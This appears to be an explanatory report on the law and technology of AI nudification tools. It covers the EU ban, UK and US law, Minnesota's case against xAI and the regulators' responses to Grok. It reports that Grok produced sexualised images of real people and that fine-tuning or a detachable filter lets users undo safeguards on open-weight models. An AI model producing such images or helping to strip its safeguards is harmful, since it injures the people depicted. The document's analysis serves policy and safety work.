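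In BODYBENCH, the newest independent evaluation of protection against nudification, protection failed even when the editing model stayed the same. The best method, AdvPaint, worked well only when the abuser altered the exact area the noise was made for. In the worst case, photographs protected with AdvPaint scored lower than unprotected photographs had in the basic test.

Someone who relies on such noise may therefore post photographs they would otherwise have kept private. The noise also doesn't protect pictures that are already online, or that a school, employer or friend posts without it.

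## What does the law now require of those who build and host these tools?

Laws against intimate imagery mostly apply to the person who makes or shares a picture, or to the website that carries it. On 2 December 2026 the European Union (EU) also began to ban some of the tools. Minnesota had done so four months earlier, but a federal appeals court suspended its law in October. None of these laws requires concept erasure, though erasure may count in a developer's favour under the EU law.

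### The European ban

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two practices to those forbidden by Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Point (ba) covers an AI system that "generates or manipulates realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without consent. The consent must be explicit and cover the making of that particular material. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, and makes no exception for consent.

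The ban treats providers, who put a system on the market or into service, differently from deployers, who use one. A provider is in breach if the system's intended purpose is to make such material. A provider of any other system is in breach only if all three of these conditions hold:

- the system's design, training or features make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome";
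- users can obtain it "without requiring significant technical modification";
- the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A general-purpose editor can therefore fall under the ban even if its developer didn't intend it to undress people, unless it has adequate safeguards. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the law through the European Parliament, called it an "outright ban" on nudification apps, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. That description is accurate for dedicated apps but not for general-purpose editors.

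Under Recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned output, allowing for foreseeable misuse. Its examples include data cleaning, refusal training, filters, limits on use, detection of abuse and ways to report it. Recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, guide interpretation but create no duties of their own.

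The regulation sets no acceptable failure rate. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, but under the recital a sufficient reduction is enough. The meaning of "reproducible" is also open to argument. If a service blocks nearly every attempt but a user can still get a picture after hundreds of tries, a regulator could decide either way on whether the service complies.

The ban covers only realistic pictures that show a person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The person must look realistic, but the scene need not, so a believable nude of a real politician on the moon would count, but a cartoon would not. Partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity fall outside the ban. It would therefore allow most pictures of women in ordinary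 bikinis, which made up much of what Grok posted in January. Belgium's digital minister nonetheless backed the rule in negotiations as the "Grok amendment", according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

The ban also excludes edits that neither increase the exposure in an existing intimate picture nor change the sexual activity it shows, such as improving contrast or brightness (Recital 12). The ban would therefore not cover a tool that sharpens a stolen intimate photograph, though spreading the photograph may break other laws.

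Deployers breach the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the banned material, so accidental results and lawful work with a badly protected tool do not count. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use. If a teenager at home uses a tool to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude, the ban applies to the tool's provider, and the teenager's conduct is left to criminal law.

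### Three test cases

A dedicated nudification app exists to produce the banned material, so forbidding misuse in its terms would not make it lawful. An app for adults who want intimate pictures of themselves could be lawful, but under recital 12 its provider should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A box in which the uploader promises to have permission would probably not be enough, because the person shown has not confirmed it. It is sensible to look for evidence outside the picture, because the picture itself doesn't show consent.

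For a general editor with filters, the legal outcome depends on how good the filters are. After the Grok episode, no provider can plausibly call such misuse unforeseeable. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Alibaba's hosted editor blocked far fewer unsafe instructions than Google's or OpenAI's, and a company whose filters lagged as far behind on nudification would struggle to call its safeguards state of the art. The word "demonstrably" also means the provider needs evidence. OpenAI's published results, for example, do not give a separate figure for edits of uploaded photographs, which is the figure a regulator would most want.

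The case is much harder when a user undoes the erasure in an open-weight model, for example by fine-tuning it to generate nudity again after the developer erased that concept and released the weights.

It isn't certain that the ban applies to the release. Article 5 covers AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as one component of a system, so a developer might argue that weights alone are not yet a system. But recital 12 mentions open-source releases in its discussion of safeguards, and the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to anything Article 5 prohibits. A developer who publishes weights together with working software would be unwise to rely on this argument.

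If the ban does apply, the developer's position depends on whether undoing the erasure is a "significant technical modification", which the regulation does not define. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and takes some equipment and knowledge, which suggests it is significant. But Liu and Zhang found that it can take only minutes, and once someone shares the result as a LoRA, other users only have to load the file.

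Removing a filter from downloaded code is even easier. Under recital 12, providers should account for foreseeable ways around their safeguards that need no significant modification. A developer who protects open weights only with a detachable filter therefore has a weaker case than one who has also erased the concept. This may be the best legal argument for erasure, but it fails if regulators decide that a few minutes of fine-tuning is not a significant modification.

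A user who publishes the restored model as a nudification tool becomes a provider of a system with a banned purpose. The original developer may still have to respond to reports of circumvention, but only with measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a reasonable response might be to strengthen the next version and ask hosts to remove the altered model.

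The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces that draft guidelines on these prohibitions are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Until the final version appears, developers of open-weight models have to judge for themselves what counts as significant modification.

### Enforcement and the duties of hosts

Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The law firm Cooley notes that systems already on the market get no exemption. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and anyone can complain to them or go to court. The Commission supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms, which should include Grok on X.

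Enforcement may be uneven at first. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, as The Brussels Times reported. Belgium had chosen a lead authority, but its parliament had not yet passed the law needed to appoint it.

A site that hosts other people's models or demos is not automatically their provider. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, a host is generally not liable for users' illegal material until it knows about it, and must then act quickly. Larger platforms must also assess and reduce risks. On the day the ban began to apply, the European Commission sent questions under the DSA to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they keep nudification apps from spreading through their services.

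Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Targeted and Ignored* that this still leaves most of the harm unaddressed, because it happens on small sites, often outside the EU. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that 50 members were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the women members. But only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images online at the time. Twenty-two appeared on "gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudification tool next to a person's biography or portrait.

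A ban on the tool may not be enough, because a gateway page may contain no illegal image and its owner may not provide the tool. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover such pages and the misuse of open-weight models. They also want app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain name sellers to be required to check whom they serve. These firms are easier to reach than an anonymous developer abroad, and Civitai has already removed its models of real people under pressure from payment processors.

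### The United Kingdom

British law has separate rules for the image, the tool and the platform. Since February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to create, or ask someone else to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent. The Youth Justice Legal Centre explains that possessing or distributing CSAM is a crime whether the image is AI-made or a photograph. Children who make such images of classmates can also be prosecuted, though the authorities can caution them instead.

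The British government's Crime and Policing Bill made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. In December 2025 ministers said they would also ban nudification tools. Recent British legislation addresses such tools, according to Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery*.

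The offence for CSAM generators depends on what someone made or adapted the tool to do, so it applies more clearly to a LoRA trained on abuse images than to a general model that can be misused. The European test of foreseeable output is broader, because it can apply to a developer who did not design the tool to produce that output.

The same bill let the government authorise AI companies and child-protection groups to test, under set conditions, whether a model produces CSAM. Developers could not lawfully do this before, because making the image is a crime even in a test. Under recital 13 of the European regulation, the ban should not prevent legitimate testing of whether a system complies, where national law provides a defence. According to OpenAI, American law still rules out such tests. Lawful testing would also help erasure researchers, who now have to use harmless stand-ins for CSAM.

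New British rules require platforms to remove AI-made NCII within 48 hours, as Shultz and colleagues note. EU law sets no fixed deadline. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, planned to recommend that certain platforms use hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. Digital Watch reported that Ofcom expected this to take effect in autumn 2026 if Parliament approved. Hash matching can stop a victim's picture from reappearing, but it can't detect a newly made one.

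### The United States

The main federal law is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. xAI's promise on reported pictures sets the same deadline. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. The Act does not regulate what an image generator can produce, and the removal duty starts only after a picture has been posted on a platform and reported.

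The DEFIANCE Act, aimed mainly at the users of these tools, would let victims sue for damages without waiting for a prosecutor. They could sue people who make sexual deepfakes with intent to share them, or who share or solicit them. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026, during the Grok episode, and sent it to the House of Representatives.

Minnesota's law prohibits AI technology that generates a realistic "intimate part" not present in the original image, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, AI Challenge Watch's record of the lawsuit against the law. MPR News (2026) reports that companies could face a penalty of $500,000 for each unlawful use, with exceptions where the work requires technical or artistic skill. These exceptions resemble the European condition about technical modification, since both laws focus on tools that make abuse easy.

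The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) records that 197 lawmakers voted for the law and one against. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before it took effect, and the case then moved quickly:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 July | A federal judge refused to stop the law from taking effect, because xAI had waited nearly three months to ask |
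| 1 August | The law took effect |
| 4 September | The judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed |
| 2 October | A federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law |

MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that the judge in the September ruling found no immediate and irreparable harm to xAI. The ruling did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The block of 2 October, reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), was temporary, not a final judgment that the law is unconstitutional.

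### Do these bans restrict lawful speech?

xAI makes two related arguments. It says that Minnesota restricts speech because of its content, which American courts view with particular suspicion. It also says that the law is overbroad, meaning that it prohibits too much lawful speech compared with the unlawful material it properly covers. The US Justice Department backed xAI in the case, as Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, reports.

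The company's complaint gives satire, restored or animated family photographs and creative projects as examples of what users would lose. Most of these don't involve adding intimate parts to anyone, so the law would not forbid them. A stronger argument is that a company facing such penalties will block far more than the law requires. If a service lets through one forbidden picture in every 100,000 edits, ten million edits produce 100 violations and potentially $50 million in penalties. Switching off some editing features may then be cheaper than trying to perfect the filters.

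xAI did in fact change Grok in Minnesota after the law took effect, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. This supports the claim that the law affected ordinary users, but it also shows that a company can adjust its service for one state. How much lawful editing has to go depends on how well filters work. Google's and OpenAI's editors wrongly blocked few edits of ordinary photographs in the tests by Yang and colleagues, but under a penalty for each picture a company would have reason to tighten its filters until more harmless edits failed.

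Minnesota replies that xAI is challenging the whole law before anyone has enforced it. A 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Moody v. NetChoice*, made such challenges difficult by requiring courts to weigh a law's unconstitutional uses against its constitutional ones. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that xAI effectively concedes that many uses of the law are constitutional, and has not come close to showing that any unconstitutional uses outweigh them. If the state is right, a satirist or an artist could still challenge the law in a particular case.

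According to Klasfeld, the trial judge found that the state had an evident interest in curbing these images and said xAI did not dispute it. This does not settle the case, because a law with a good purpose can still prohibit too much.

Recital 14 of the European regulation addresses the same objection. It states that the bans interfere with free expression and the freedom to run a business, but that the interference is justified and closely tailored. It notes that the ban on intimate material covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people who have not consented, and that providers of general tools need only reasonable and adequate safeguards. A single failure therefore doesn't automatically put a provider in breach, which reduces the pressure to block everything doubtful.

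The European ban still restricts some speech that seems lawful. It has no exception for satire, so a tool intended for realistic nudes of politicians would be illegal even if every picture were plainly a joke. This seems a small loss given the harm a realistic picture does to the person shown, and a caricaturist can make the same point with a cartoon. Excluding bikini pictures from the ban protects swimwear catalogues, but it also means the ban doesn't protect victims of the kind of picture that prompted the law.

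### What regulators did about Grok

Regulators had to respond to the Grok episode with existing laws, because the European ban did not apply until eleven months later.

| Regulator | Law | Action in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January |
| California's attorney general | State law | Opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January, and two days later demanded that it stop creating and distributing the images |
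| Canada's privacy commissioner | Federal privacy law | Widened an existing investigation of X on 15 January to include xAI |
| European Commission | DSA | Opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January |
| Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Data-protection law | Opened an investigation of X and xAI |

Ofcom and the Commission were examining how X managed risk. Under the Online Safety Act and the DSA, a platform can be at fault for introducing a feature without properly assessing its risks, even if it later removes every picture. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act and 6% of worldwide turnover under the DSA.

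The Canadian investigation instead applied privacy law, examining whether the companies had valid consent to use people's personal information to create deepfakes. A recognisable face is personal information whatever the person is wearing, so privacy law can cover the bikini pictures that the new European ban leaves out. It also focuses on the person in the uploaded photograph, who in most of these cases was not the user who agreed to the service's terms.

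The law firm Wiggin notes the ICO's investigation and describes a joint statement in which regulators commit to sharing information about AI-made images of real people. That could help when one service operates in dozens of countries. But each regulator has to apply its own law, and a company might restrict a feature only where a regulator has acted, as xAI did in Minnesota.

### Do the rules mention erasure or training data?

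Of these laws, only the European regulation clearly takes account of how a developer trained the model. Under Article 5, training is one of the things that can make banned output foreseeable, and recital 12 lists data cleaning and refusal training as possible safeguards. Neither mentions concept erasure, but the recital's list consists of examples, so a developer can present erasure as another technical measure.

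To show convincingly that a safeguard works, the developer would need to test it against the kind of misuse it is meant to prevent. A low rate of nudity in images generated from text prompts is weak evidence of how the model will edit a real person's photograph. A record of CSAM files deleted from the training data would not show that the safeguard works either, because models can combine the concepts that remain.

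The American laws apply to results. The Take It Down Act covers published images, and Minnesota's law covers the images a tool produces. Minnesota would treat a company that erased nudity from its model the same as one that relied on filters if their services produced the same image. Under the European test, the two could be treated differently if they had released their weights, because a user can delete a filter more easily than retrain a model.
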